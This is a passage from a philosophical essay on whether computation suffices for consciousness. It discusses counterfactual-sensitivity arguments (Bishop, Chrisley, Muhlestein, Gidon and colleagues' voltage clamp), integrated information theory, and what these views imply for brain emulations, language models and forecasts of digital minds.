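Bishop adapted his argument from one that Chalmers uses to defend machine consciousness. In Chalmers's *fading qualia* argument ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience), as in his argument about the dancing colours, silicon chips gradually replace a person's neurons. If the silicon brain had no experience, the person's experience would presumably fade during the replacement. But because the chips do the same job as the neurons, she would still believe and say that the red in front of her was vivid. Chalmers finds it implausible that someone thinking clearly could be so wrong about her own experience. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) considers this the strongest argument that consciousness doesn't depend on a particular material, but doubts that it succeeds.

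In a short reply on his website, Chalmers points out that the person with the chips keeps her beliefs, while Bishop's robot probably doesn't. Each deletion removes some of the robot's ability to respond, and together the deletions gradually destroy its beliefs and other cognitive states. If its experience fades along with them, there is never a clear-thinking subject who is mistaken about what she feels.

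This removes the absurdity that the fading qualia argument relies on. But Bishop also objected that the fading would depend on branches the robot never takes, and the loss of beliefs depends on those branches too. Chalmers answers this objection separately. He grants that it may be hard to see how sensitivity to counterfactuals could affect something as intrinsic as experience, but says it is hard to see how *any* physical property could. Since he thinks the connection between the physical and experience is contingent, he finds it easy enough to accept that some of the relevant properties are dispositions.

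Chalmers doesn't expect physical properties to explain why there is experience at all, so he finds a connection between experience and dispositions no more mysterious than one between experience and activity. A materialist computationalist who hopes to explain a toothache by what goes on in the brain will find it much harder to treat the two connections alike.

Bishop also imagines that the link between the first robot's camera and its image memory breaks, leaving a red square permanently in memory. The robot will now report red whatever is in front of it, as the clockwork robot does, but we wouldn't expect this to end its experience. Chalmers agrees that such a system could be conscious, because its cognitive processes can still respond to differences deeper inside the system. He compares an ordinary person, a blind person and a humanoid programmed to go through a single series of brain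 states, and thinks it most plausible that the first two are conscious and the humanoid isn't.

The humanoid is an imperfect test because it probably differs from the blind person in more than its counterfactuals. If each of its brain states comes from a stored list, the states don't cause one another, and this may be why it seems unconscious. A better test would be to remove only the blind person's neurons that were going to stay silent and leave the active ones alone. It is much less obvious that her experience would change in that case.

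The philosopher Gary Bartlett has described computationalists as facing a dilemma. If computing doesn't require sensitivity to inputs, then rocks compute. The requirement is plausible for cognition but less so for experience. Somebody who could produce only the answer to 2 + 3 wouldn't know how to add, because knowing how to add includes being able to add other numbers. But a person could smell roses without being able to smell anything else.

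### Two ways to shorten a program

At a conference in Tucson, the philosopher Ron Chrisley objected to Bishop's claim that the robots do the same thing on the actual run (*Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, 2006). As Bishop reports it, the objection is that deleting a branch also means changing or deleting the instruction that tests which branch to take, so the original robot carries out the test while the altered one goes straight to the next state. *A new light on computation* (Conscious Entities, 2012) raises a similar doubt about whether a program goes through the same states once its unused branches are gone.

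Bishop answers by keeping the tests. He imagines a virtual robot in a virtual room, so that its input is known in advance, and two compilers, programs that translate code into instructions for a machine. Both use their information about the input to shorten the robot's code. Compiler A removes the unused branches together with the tests, while compiler B removes only the unused branches. A toy program with one test shows the difference:

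| Version | What it does with a red square | What it would do with a blue square |
|---|---|---|
| original | tests the colour, reports red | tests the colour, reports blue |
| after compiler A | reports red | reports red |
| after compiler B | tests the colour, reports red | tests the colour, finds no further instructions |

When shown a red square, the original and the version from compiler B carry out exactly the same instructions. Bishop applies Maudlin's supervenience thesis and concludes that both robots have the same experience, if they have any.

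This answers the objection about the tests, but Chrisley, whom Bishop quotes, also made a more general point. What a system would have done depends on its physical properties, so two robots that differ in their counterfactuals must differ physically. The code that compiler B removed would have taken up space in the robot's memory. The difference is in a part that does nothing during the run, so Bishop is in the same position as Maudlin was with the metal strips. Chalmers has even less reason to concede, because compiler B removes the robot's ability to respond differently just as compiler A does.

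Compiler B also doesn't extend Bishop's argument to the rock, because a program that still tests the colour at every step has a causal structure that the rock lacks. Bishop would have to remove the tests as well, and then Chrisley could again say that the activity had changed. The compilers sharpen the conflict between computationalism and supervenience on activity, but they don't show that rocks are conscious if robots are.

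### A film on top of a working brain

Chrisley and Chalmers could both point to something missing from Bishop's altered robots. In *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness*, Muhlestein (2013) removes the counterfactuals but leaves every part in place and working. He imagines a computer that emulates the brain of a man called Woody. The experimenters give the emulation the signals for the scent of roses and ask whether it is conscious. It replies that it is, and that it smells a lovely rose. It takes all its random numbers from a fixed table, so if the experimenters reset it and give it the same input, it goes through the same steps.

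Muhlestein then moves the emulation to an enormous Game of Life grid. Each cell has a lamp, detectors for light from the eight cells around it, and a logic unit that turns the lamp on if exactly three neighbours are lit, leaves it as it is if exactly two are lit, and otherwise turns it off. The experimenters film the lamps during one run and reset the grid. They then run it again with the same input while projecting the film onto it, so that the light falls on exactly the cells that are lighting up anyway.

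Some of the projected light scatters into the neighbouring detectors, so a cell can no longer signal "off" when the film is lighting it. Take a blinker, a pattern of three lit cells that alternates between a row and a column with each tick. If we project a film of a blinker onto a grid that starts with the same row, every cell does what it would have done without the film. But if the grid starts empty, the film makes the blinker appear anyway. In Woody's case, a different input would almost certainly end in chaos, because the film would keep adding lights where they didn't belong.

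So if consciousness requires sensitivity to counterfactuals, Woody stops being conscious when the projector comes on, although every cell still applies the rule and gets the same result. Muhlestein then adds a device that compares the input with the original and switches off the projector if they differ. The whole system can now deal with any input, so Woody should be conscious again, although the device has only checked the input. The experimenters could even replace the device with a promise to switch off the projector before they change the input. How conscious Woody is would then depend on how reliably they keep their promises.

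Muhlestein considers an objection like Hardcastle's about multiplication and replies with a parable. In it, some people believe that multiplying 6 by 7 produces both 42 and a wonderful phenomenon called "Life-the-Universe-and-Everything-ness". The film doesn't change the answer, but it should trouble these people because they say the phenomenon occurs only when the multiplication really takes place, and the film blurs the difference between a computation and a recording of one.

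Muhlestein says that anyone who still insists on sensitivity to counterfactuals needs a non-physical explanation of why Woody loses consciousness. This goes too far, because a projector is physical and a computationalist can include it in the physical state on which Woody's experience depends. But then it is as hard to say where Woody ends as it was with Olympia and the watchman.

The projector also contributes light. To keep the total the same, Muhlestein suggests that each lamp could shine at four times the brightness its neighbours need when the projector is off, and at twice the brightness they need when it is on, with the film supplying the other half of the light. He argues that this can't matter to a computationalist, any more than clock speed does, and that photons of the same wavelength are identical. Someone who ties experience to physical activity might still care where the light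 comes from. A device that did nothing at all would pose a stronger challenge to the computationalist.

### Replaying activity into a simulated brain

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, describe such a device. Their work grew out of a thought experiment they published in 2022, in which researchers record the voltage of every neuron in a person's brain during a conscious experience and later play the recording back into the same neurons. The replay keeps the material and the activity but removes the causal relations between the neurons, whereas replacing neurons with silicon keeps those relations but changes the material. If neural activity causes experience, the replay should cause it too. They extended this idea until disconnected, scattered neurons would also have to be conscious, much as in Zuboff's story, a conclusion they regarded as absurd.

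The 2025 paper applies the method to computation. Gidon and colleagues used NEURON, a program for simulating nerve cells, to build a "brain" of five identical neurons, *a* to *e*, with two input nodes connected to *a* and *b*. Each neuron receives signals from three of the others, and none fires without input. The connections weaken by half after each signal and then recover, which prevents runaway firing. Green light activates both input nodes, and all five neurons fire. Red light activates only one node, and only *b* fires. Under blue light, only *a* fires.

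The researchers recorded the voltages of all five neurons under green light and replayed them with a simulated *voltage clamp*. Neuroscientists use this device to hold a cell at a chosen voltage. It compares the cell's actual voltage with the target and injects current only when they differ. With the green recording as the target, the clamp had these effects:

| Light | Clamp | Current from the clamp | Neurons that fire |
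|---|---|---|---|
| green | off | none | all five |
| red | off | none | *b* only |
| none | on | replaces the missing input to *a* and *b* | all five |
| red | on | replaces the missing input to *a* | all five |
| green | on | none | all five |

In the special case in the last row, the neurons are already following the recording, so the clamp has nothing to correct. They fire as they would have without it, and for the same reasons. But the clamp would have forced the same activity on them under red light or in the dark, so no other outcome is possible. Gidon and colleagues call the clamp a "counterfactual eraser". They distinguish a clamp that is switched off from one that is on but has nothing to correct.

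Gidon and colleagues assume that computing the hue gives the subject an experience of it. With the clamp on, the network can go through only one sequence of states, so the original computation is reduced to a trivial one. According to a functionalist, the experience should therefore change or disappear. But under green light the clamp does nothing to the brain, and Gidon and colleagues ask how it could then change what somebody experiences. They conclude that the result "challenges the notion that consciousness arises from computation" in artificial or biological brains.

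The simulation does not measure experience. Readers don't have to believe that five simulated neurons see green, and Gidon and colleagues invite sceptics to substitute a larger computation. This kind of simulation tests whether a set of claims is consistent. It shows that a network's activity can stay the same when the network can no longer do anything else, which we could also have worked out from how a clamp works. We can't infer from the voltages whether the experience would also stay the same unless we already assume that experience follows activity.

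The special case would also be hard to reproduce in living tissue, because real neurons are noisy and never repeat themselves exactly. Gidon and colleagues say that a replay could cancel the electrical effects of the new noise and restore those of the recorded noise. But a clamp that did this would constantly inject current. A clamp could be switched on and do nothing only in a simulation, or in a brain that behaved just as predictably.

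A computationalist can accept the results and deny that the clamp changed the brain's computation. A wine glass packed in foam won't break when dropped, but it is still fragile. Similarly, the neurons under the clamp may keep their tendency to respond differently to red light, even though the clamp would prevent them from doing so. Gidon and colleagues argue that it doesn't matter whether we call the clamp external, because presenting a different light shows that the organisation of the system has changed. But this test shows only how the brain and clamp respond together, just as dropping the packed glass shows only that it doesn't break while packed.

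This reply also works for Muhlestein's projector, and perhaps for Maudlin's strips of metal, which leave the gears themselves unchanged. It doesn't work for a rusty chain or code a compiler has deleted, because the part that would have responded is damaged or missing.

Gidon and colleagues say that the neurons still cause one another to fire under the idle clamp, and they note that this depends on a mechanistic view of causation. On a simple counterfactual view, one neuron's firing causes another's only if the second wouldn't have fired without the first, and with the clamp on, it would have fired anyway. But this simple view gives the wrong answer in ordinary cases where an unused backup would have produced the same effect. If an assassin shoots somebody while a second assassin stands ready in case the first one misses, the first assassin killed the victim, even though the victim would have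 died either way.

Two comparisons in the paper make the functionalist's position look stranger. Suppose that instead of using the clamp, we give the subject glasses that turn every colour green. Her brain activity under green light is the same in both cases, and in neither could her neurons have reacted to red. Yet for the functionalist, the glasses don't affect her experience, because her brain's own computation is intact, while the clamp may abolish her experience. The second comparison is with an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Jones has decided to commit a crime, and a device in his brain will make him do it if he changes his mind. He doesn't, so the device never acts. Frankfurt held that Jones is responsible even though he couldn't have done otherwise. Gidon and colleagues ask whether a functionalist could hold Jones responsible if a clamp that also did nothing might have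 taken away his consciousness.

They suggest that experience may depend on "natural counterfactuals", which are part of the brain's own make-up and which nobody can erase without physically altering it. This would make the idle clamp harmless, but the underlying puzzle would remain. If a silent neuron dies, the brain's natural counterfactuals change even if the brain's activity doesn't. If experience depends on those counterfactuals, the neuron's death could change what somebody feels at the time.

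### Silent neurons and neurons that cannot fire

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues developed, accepts that consequence. The theory identifies consciousness with the power of a physical system's parts to affect one another as a whole. It uses a quantity called Φ (phi), which researchers calculate from a table of the probabilities that each possible state will lead to each other state. If we count each neuron in the five-neuron brain as either firing or silent, the brain has 2⁵ = 32 possible states, so the table has 32 rows and 32 columns. Without the clamp, the next state depends on the present one. With the clamp on, all 32 states would lead to whatever state comes next in the recording, so every row is the same. Φ falls sharply because the present state makes no difference to what follows.

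According to Gidon and colleagues, a brain could have a high Φ on this theory even if all its neurons were silent, as long as they could still affect one another. The theory therefore predicts that silent neurons contribute to experience if they are able to fire, but not if something prevents them from firing. So a drug that blocked a group of silent neurons could change what somebody experiences without changing which neurons fired.

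The theory ties experience to the physical system rather than the program, so it isn't a form of computationalism. Gidon and colleagues say their clamp poses no formal challenge to the theory, because the clamp changes the system itself even when it doesn't change what the system does. But they admit the result is as counterintuitive for this theory as it is for computationalism. A supporter of Maudlin's premise would object to both views.

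Suppose researchers blocked neurons that respond only to red while a woman looked at a green light. As with any test of this kind, if her brain activity stayed the same, the researchers couldn't detect a change in her experience from her answer. If she answered differently, the block must have changed some of her brain activity, and rival theories could explain her answer by that change.

Asking her later wouldn't help either, because her memory of the green light depends on the traces that the activity left, and these would be the same with or without the block. If the light were red, the block would change her report, but only because it would silence neurons that would otherwise have fired. That test would show that the blocked neurons contribute when they are needed, which nobody disputes.

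Evidence could still bear on the question indirectly. If surprising predictions of integrated information theory about anaesthesia or brain damage came true, that would be a reason to take its claim about silent neurons seriously. But the support would be weak if a rival theory made the same predictions from neural activity alone.

### Saying that the replay is conscious

We can avoid most of these puzzles by saying that the experience never stops. On this view, Bishop's robots all see red if the first one does, the film makes no difference to Woody, and the subject under the clamp goes on seeing green. Brent Meeker was willing to say the same about Marchal's film. The view keeps experience tied to activity, as brain scientists usually assume, and no observation counts against it. If the replay reached the muscles, a replayed person would describe her experience exactly as she did before.

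How hard it is to believe that a replayed brain is conscious depends on the kind of replay. Under the idle clamp, the brain does everything it normally does, and few people would find it hard to believe that it is conscious. Gidon and colleagues also describe a cruder replay that overwrites each neuron's voltage regardless of what the neurons are doing, so the signals they send one another have no effect. If the brain is conscious under this replay, consciousness doesn't need the connections between neurons, and Zuboff's scattered brain should be conscious too.

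If connections don't matter, we lose any clear reason for grouping one set of neurons together. Among the world's billions of people, five neurons in five different heads are probably firing right now in much the same pattern as the five simulated neurons. We would have as much reason to attribute the experience to them as to the original five. A match is harder to find for longer patterns and more neurons, but we are free to pick the neurons after seeing how they fired, just as Putnam was free to pick his labels.

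Computationalists have an even harder time limiting which things are conscious, because on their view the material doesn't matter either. Five doorbells ringing in the right pattern would do as well as five neurons. Computationalists relied on sensitivity to counterfactuals to explain why a rock doesn't run every program. If they drop that requirement so that the replay can still count as conscious, they need another way to rule out rocks. Muhlestein considers dropping it but concludes that too many things would then be conscious, so he gives up computationalism instead.

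An intermediate view is that experience depends on what actually causes what. On this view, the subject sees green under the idle clamp, because her neurons still drive one another, but not when electrodes overwrite them all. When the light is red and the clamp plays the green recording, it supplies one missing input and the rest of the network responds as usual. She might well see green then, as Penfield's patients saw flashes when he stimulated the visual cortex. This view isn't computationalism as Maudlin defined it, because two systems that satisfy the same machine table can differ in which parts drive which. It does make gradual fading easier to accept, because each time electrodes take over more neurons, they change something that is actually happening in the brain, whereas Bishop's deletions change only what would have happened.

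## What each answer implies for brain emulations and AI systems

Suppose Sam has a toothache, and engineers scan his brain and write a brain emulation, a program that reproduces his brain neuron by neuron. A computer runs it for five minutes on signals from an aching tooth and logs the state of every simulated neuron at every step. The program takes its random numbers from a fixed table, so the same signals always lead to the same steps. The engineers can repeat the run, play back the log, or delete the branches of the program that the run didn't use. We can also imagine a similar program that nobody ever runs.

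Whether there is a toothache in each case depends on how one resolves the conflict between computationalism and parallelism. The table compares Maudlin's position, Marchal's, the view that idle parts count and the view that replays are conscious:

| Case | Maudlin | Marchal | Idle parts count | Replays are conscious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| live run | perhaps, depending on what the hardware does | the toothache exists anyway | yes | yes |
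| same run repeated | same as the live run | no new toothache | yes | yes |
| playback of the log | perhaps not, even if the live run hurts | no new toothache | no | yes |
| unused branches removed | same as the live run | the original toothache is unaffected | it may change or stop | yes |
| program never run | no | the toothache exists anyway | no | no |

Computationalists who count idle parts will say that the live run of a detailed enough emulation involves a toothache. On Maudlin's view, the program doesn't determine whether there is a toothache, but a machine with the brain's pattern of electrical activity, or of causes and effects, might be conscious. An ordinary computer doesn't obviously have either pattern, because a limited number of processors update the stored numbers for billions of simulated neurons. A chip with a separate circuit for each neuron might have both.

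People often object that a simulated brain shouldn't make a computer conscious, since a simulated hurricane doesn't make it windy. Kanai and Ma reply that this depends on what consciousness is. If it depends on brain chemistry, an emulation lacks it, just as simulated water lacks real molecules. But if it depends on causal organisation, a computer running what we call a simulation might really have that organisation, though Kanai and Ma don't claim that conventional computers do.

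When the engineers repeat the run, the activity is the same, so Maudlin's premise implies the same experience as before, if there was one. On a real computer, though, the operating system may store a neuron's numbers in different memory cells the second time, so the activity is the same only if we ignore which cells were used. Ignoring that detail, though seemingly harmless, is a decision about which physical details matter to experience, and the premise alone doesn't settle which ones do.

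To play back the log, the computer copies the first recorded state into memory, then the second, and so on. A commenter in the forum discussion *Consciousness of simulations and uploads* describes a similar case, in which the log of one brain is used to build another whose neurons ignore their inputs. Computationalists who count idle parts will say that playback produces no pain, because changing one neuron's state would have no effect on the states that follow. For much the same reason, Kanai and Ma deny that a movie of a brain is conscious.

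The log is a harder case than the idle voltage clamp for people who think replays are conscious, because playback changes the computer's physical activity from calculating numbers to copying them. They can say that playback hurts only if they treat the succession of stored states as the only activity that matters. Maudlin doesn't have to accept that assumption, so he could attribute a toothache to the live run but not to the playback.

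If the engineers delete the unused branches but keep the tests, Maudlin must say that the trimmed program has whatever experience the original had. Computationalists who think idle parts matter can't be sure. The trimmed program no longer emulates Sam, since it couldn't cope if his telephone rang, but it may still be one of the many programs sufficient for a toothache. Nobody has a rule for deciding how much can be deleted before it no longer is. For Marchal, the deletions don't affect the original computation or its toothache, and the trimmed program may or may not be accompanied by the same experience.

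If experience requires activity, a program that nobody runs has no toothache. People who think idle parts matter can agree, because idle parts help determine which computation a *running* machine performs, and a program stored on a disk in a drawer performs none. Kanai and Ma also exclude a file containing a connectome, a map of all the connections in a brain. Marchal doesn't think the disk is conscious either, but he thinks the toothache belongs to a computation that arithmetic already contains. Another commenter in *Consciousness of simulations and uploads* went further, deciding that a consistent description of a mind is enough, even if it exists nowhere. Marchal wouldn't accept that, because he distinguishes a computation from a description of one.

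### Digital minds without computationalism

Maudlin's answer to the live run is "perhaps" because the failure of computationalism would show only that running the right program isn't enough, not that a machine running it lacks whatever else is needed. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* likewise says that someone can reject computationalism and still accept that digital systems could be conscious if their hardware meets certain architectural conditions. Someone can also accept a broad form of computationalism but deny that digital systems could be conscious, for example by holding that the necessary computation is analog, using physical magnitudes directly instead of digits.

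The LessWrong post *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* reaches a similar conclusion, although its author's confidence in computationalism had fallen from about 80% to about 30%. The author still thought conscious AI was possible. If consciousness does something useful in animals, engineers who want the same ability in a machine might build in whatever property produces consciousness, even if that property isn't computational.

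The post is less careful about brain emulations. It claims that if computationalism is wrong, simplified simulations of brains will not be conscious, and warns of a future full of simulations that people wrongly believe to have moral value. But the claim doesn't follow from computationalism being wrong. It would follow if experience depended on biochemical details that the simulations left out. The post also argues for this, but it is a separate claim about brains. Without it, a simplified emulation might be conscious on one kind of hardware and not on another.

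This would make consciousness harder to test for. Two data centres could run the same emulation on different chips and get the same words, including the same complaints of toothache. If only one set of chips had the causal structure needed for consciousness, talking to the emulation would not reveal which one.

### What switching on a machine would do

Giving up parallelism causes a different problem. Suppose an engineer hesitates to start the emulation because it will be in pain. If the pain depends on the machine's activity, she can prevent it by leaving the machine off. But if Marchal is right, the pain belongs to a computation that doesn't need her machine, and starting the program may only put her in contact with a subject whose experience exists anyway.

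Marchal's claim that a brain makes a consciousness more likely to show itself to us should also apply to a computer running an emulation. Given first-person indeterminacy, building such a computer might also matter if it went with a change in the weights of the computations that continue a person's present state. But nobody has derived these weights, so we can't say whether leaving the computer off would make painful experiences less likely for anyone.

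The engineer can't solve the problem by starting the program and giving the emulation a simulated painkiller. If arithmetic contains the computation in which the emulation gets the painkiller, it also contains the one in which the emulation doesn't. She would meet a subject who gets relief, but the subject who gets none would still exist. Someone who accepts Marchal's conclusion therefore needs to explain why our actions matter to other minds, and his argument against parallelism doesn't explain this.

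*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* quotes the philosopher Derek Shiller, who has written on how computers would have to implement a mind, asking what happens if we stop a computation halfway through an experience and resume it 1,000 years later. A believer in parallelism can say that no experience occurs during the gap, because nothing relevant is happening, and that the subject notices no gap because the memories before and after it fit together. Marchal can say that the gap is part of the machine's history but not of the experience. Both would expect the subject to report the same thing, so the report couldn't show which view is right.

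### Counting identical experiences

The table doesn't settle how many toothaches there are when the same run takes place twice. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two physical systems in exactly the same state give rise to one experience or to two that nobody could tell apart from the inside. He points out that supervenience doesn't answer this. It implies that physically identical systems have the same kind of experience, but that could be a single experience or two exactly similar ones.

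The number of experiences matters because it affects how much suffering there is. If two identical runs involve only one toothache, then making a thousand copies of an emulation in pain does no further harm, as long as the copies stay identical. If each run has its own toothache, a thousand runs involve a thousand toothaches.

Bostrom argues in *Quantity of experience* that when two machines run the same type of computation, there are two experiences. This is the natural answer for anyone who ties an experience to events in a particular machine, because each machine has its own events. Kanai and Ma agree that two systems with the relevant organisation are two instances of the process, just as two similar brains aren't one person. For Marchal, it is more natural to count one experience, since both machines carry out the same type of computation.

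If Bostrom is right, computationalists need a definition of implementation that determines not only whether a system implements a computation but how many times. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* describes one of his cases, in which somebody gradually inserts insulation into all the copper wires of a computer until it becomes two computers running the same program. There seems to be one experience at the start and two at the end. Bostrom argues that the number of identical experiences is a fraction in some cases of this general kind, where a system has varying degrees of parallelism or unreliable components. With half of the insulation in place, there might be about one and a half experiences.

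The insulation resembles Maudlin's strips of metal. Suppose that the current in the left half of each wire was never going to cross into the right half during the run. The insulation then blocks only what would have happened if the two halves had carried different signals. Someone who ties experience to activity therefore can't say that adding the insulation doubles the number of toothaches. Either there were already two before it went in, or there is still only one. If there were already two, it is hard to see why there weren't a thousand, one for each thin strand of wire. Computationalists who think counterfactuals matter have an easier answer. They can say that the insulation makes two systems by making the halves independent, but they must then accept that an idle piece of insulation can create a second sufferer.

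For language models, it isn't even clear what we should count. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) describes Chalmers's recent discussion of what people are talking to when they talk to a language model. It could be the model itself, a particular piece of hardware, a "thread" tied to the memory and context of one conversation, or a "virtual instance" that can persist across several conversations. Chalmers favours virtual instances when a single model is involved and threads when there are several. If a thousand people send the same message and get the same reply, there is one model but a thousand threads. Even if we knew that threads had experiences, we would need to answer Bostrom's question to know how many experiences there were.

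### How computers hold a program

So far we have assumed that the computer really implements the emulation. In *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness* (2023), Shiller examines this assumption for existing computers. He describes a functional organisation as a list of claims such as "if part A is in state X and part B is in state Y, then A will go into state U". To check whether a system satisfies the list, we need a *carving*, a way of dividing the system into parts and deciding what counts as each state.

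If any way of carving a system into parts will do, very strange systems qualify. One of Shiller's examples is the Number Mapper, a computer that represents the state of a whole brain as one enormous number. At each step, it looks up that number and a number for the sensory input in a table, which gives the next brain state and the behaviour. We can carve it into parts by decoding the number, but no separate piece of the machine corresponds to any neuron. In another example, an arrow points to one frozen brain after another on a gigantic wall of shelves, each time landing on the brain whose state should come next. The "pointed-to brain" changes as a living brain would, although every brain on the wall is inert.

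Nobody could build these machines, but Shiller thinks they show that the parts and states of a conscious system need some unity of their own, which he calls integrity. He then suggests more specific requirements that present-day computers may not meet:

| Possible requirement | Why a conventional computer may not meet it |
|---|---|
| The parts stand out physically. | Memory cells all look alike, and only the program determines what their contents are for. |
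| It is simple to read the state of a part from the hardware. | One has to follow long chains of references from one memory address to another. |
| The parts bring about their own changes. | Stored values stay as they are until a processor reads and replaces them. |
| The same material plays the same part over time. | Values may move to different memory cells between runs, or even during one. |
| Small disturbances make little difference. | A single wrong bit in a program can make it fail. |
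| Similar states look physically similar. | Two numbers can be close in value but have quite different patterns of bits. |
| It is settled at each moment which material belongs to a part. | A system may choose the processor for the next step only when that step is due. |

Brains do better on most of these points. Neurons stimulate one another directly, they stay in place for years, and a rough scan can show something about what a brain is doing. Shiller compares a brain to an army, whose condition we can partly judge from satellite pictures, and a computer to a corporation, whose condition depends on a lot of paperwork.

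To support two of the requirements, Shiller imagines a "brain transducer", a machine that takes in a frozen brain, calculates what state it would have been in a moment later, and builds a new frozen brain in that state from fresh atoms. Feeding each new brain back into the machine produces a sequence of brains that matches a conscious person's. Shiller's intuition is that nobody in this sequence is conscious, because the brains do nothing themselves and no material persists from one to the next. A computer running a neural network does something somewhat similar when it reads one set of values and writes the next set somewhere else.

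The requirement that parts bring about their own changes is very demanding. In Maudlin's Klara, the water troughs do nothing until the machinery reads and changes them. If the troughs were the parts that had to be active, Klara would fail the requirement even with every gear working. A computationalist who accepts the requirement has therefore conceded, even without Olympia, that satisfying a machine table isn't sufficient for experience. They could avoid this by including the processor in every part it updates, but then the parts would overlap, which conflicts with Chalmers's rule that each part needs its own region.

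Shiller concludes that current computers aren't suitable for building systems that are *unambiguously* conscious, though he doesn't claim that computers can't be conscious. He is ambivalent about most of the requirements and finds the argument from integrity for each of them fairly weak by itself. Engineers could make an emulation a clearer case of consciousness by reserving fixed memory cells for each value or by using chips that store each connection's strength where they use it. Scrambling the values so that their bit patterns showed no order would make the emulation a less plausible candidate.

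He even suggests scrambling only the parts of an emulation that process pain, in the hope of removing its suffering while keeping the rest of its experience. Relying on this would be risky, because the emulation would behave exactly as before and would still say that its tooth hurt.

Tests of behaviour can't help here. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed checking whether a machine comes up with ideas about consciousness, such as wondering about an afterlife, without any training on them. Shiller points out that any system with our functional organisation would pass, including the Number Mapper.

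### Integrated information theory and ordinary computers

Supporters of integrated information theory hold that a perfect simulation of a brain on an ordinary computer would not be conscious, because the theory's measure of consciousness, Φ, can differ between systems that do the same thing.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* reproduces an example with three small circuits. Each has three on-off units and produces an output for every eight inputs it counts. All three go through corresponding sequences of states, but their units are connected differently. The first circuit has a high Φ and the second a lower one. The third has a Φ of zero as a whole, because it splits into smaller systems. According to integrated information theory, then, we could know everything about what a circuit computes and still not know whether it is conscious.

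Chalmers asked why this should rule out conventional computers, since they can run programs that behave just like the high-Φ circuits. The theory allows us to look for Φ at different levels of description, so perhaps the program itself has a high Φ. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Φ stays low at every level because even the simulated circuit works through components such as a processor that carries out instructions one after another.

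Kanai and Ma question how the theory's supporters choose the units. If we start with the transistors, we have already decided to treat the system as a computer. A combination of many hardware variables might be a better unit for describing how the system itself is organised. They also question the theory's exclusion postulate, under which a system is conscious only at the level where its integration is greatest. Without that postulate, an emulation could be conscious at the level of its simulated neurons, whatever was true of the transistors. The negative verdict depends on these assumptions, but questioning them doesn't show that Φ is high in any actual computer.

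The theory allows for conscious digital hardware. Shiller notes that it implies certain complex arrangements of logic gates would be conscious, even if they did nothing intelligent. An emulation of Sam might therefore feel nothing on an ordinary processor but have a toothache on a chip whose circuits were connected like his neurons.

### Language models with idle experts

Some language models already contain a lot of machinery that is idle at any given moment. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, many layers contain multiple sub-networks called experts, and a small router selects a few of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word). Maudlin and Shiller don't discuss these models, so the comparison with Olympia is only an illustration.

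Suppose a layer has 64 experts and the router picks two for each token. While the model writes a short answer, the router never picks 20 of the experts. An engineer deletes those 20 and runs the model again with the same question and the same random numbers, and it gives the same answer. If the router still scores all 64 places before choosing, the deletion is like the change made by Bishop's compiler B, which removed unused branches but kept the tests.

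If the model had any experience while producing the answer, Maudlin would say that the deletion did not affect it. A computationalist who counts idle parts would have to accept that the deletion might have affected it, because the model lost some of its ability to respond to other questions. But as with Maudlin's cut synapse, there is no contradiction, because the remaining parts might still be enough for the same experience.

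In real systems, it is also harder to say which parts are idle. A company may process many people's requests together, so an expert that is unused in one conversation may be in use for another at the same time. Whether it counts as idle depends on whether the possible subject is the conversation or the whole machine. Chalmers raised this question when he asked what we are talking to.

### Which objections rule out digital consciousness?

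*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* sorts 14 objections by how much they would show if they succeeded. It also separates objections about a system's inputs and outputs from those about its algorithm and those about its physical structure. By degree of force, the 14 objections fall into three groups:

| If the objection succeeds | Objections |
|---|---|
| Computationalism is wrong or incomplete, but digital consciousness remains possible. | limits of computer architecture; the role of physical time; triviality and counterfactuals; a fundamental role for life; quantum properties |
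| Digital consciousness is unlikely or hard to achieve. | too much computation; problems about representation; biological complexity |
| Digital consciousness is impossible. | Gödel's theorem; chaotic dynamics; the need for analog processing; integrated information theory; slicing a computer in two; electromagnetic fields |

Maudlin's argument belongs with the objections about counterfactuals, so digital consciousness would still be possible even if the argument fully succeeded. The objection from physical time also leaves it possible. If an experience has to unfold at a certain speed, a program's list of steps leaves out something important, but engineers could build a computer that ran at that speed.

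Some of the placements are open to dispute. Integrated information theory counts against consciousness in conventional computers, but it allows some arrangements of logic gates to be conscious, so "impossible" is too strong for digital hardware in general. The thought experiment of slicing a computer in two shows at most that computationalism has strange consequences for the number of experiences. Bostrom accepts such consequences and doesn't conclude that computers can't be conscious. Shiller and three coauthors of the paper say that they disagree about the arguments and that some objections could go in more than one place.

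### Estimates and forecasts

Chandaria and colleagues try to turn disagreements like these into probabilities. They assume that experience supervenes on a system's organisation and ask how detailed a description of that organisation must be. Their five levels of description are behaviour, computation, intrinsic causal structure, the organism, and the organism together with its environment. Someone using their method assigns a probability to each level being the one that matters, then assesses how well a given system does at each.

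The resulting probabilities that current language models are conscious range from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions. This spread shows how sensitive the answer is to a person's starting point, and Chandaria and colleagues warn against treating it as an established range. Maudlin's argument affects one of the inputs, because anyone persuaded by it should move some probability from the level of computation to more detailed levels, such as causal structure. Marchal would object to an earlier assumption, that experience depends on the organisation of a particular physical system.

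Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 people for forecasts in February and March 2025. The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system with the capacity for subjective experience. They told participants to consider only those whose lives could go about as well or as badly as a typical human's. The median answers were:

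| Question | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Are digital minds possible in principle? | 90% |
| Will anybody ever create one? | 73% |
| Will one exist by 2030? | 20% |
| By 2040? | 40% |
| By 2050? | 50% |
| By 2100? | 65% |

Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of system to be capable of experience in principle, but expected the first digital minds to be AI systems built with machine learning. When they were asked to assume that such a system would exist by 2040, their median forecast was that within five years digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. This total assumes that each mind counts separately, so if some were exact duplicates in the same state, it would depend on whether Bostrom is right that duplicates have separate experiences.

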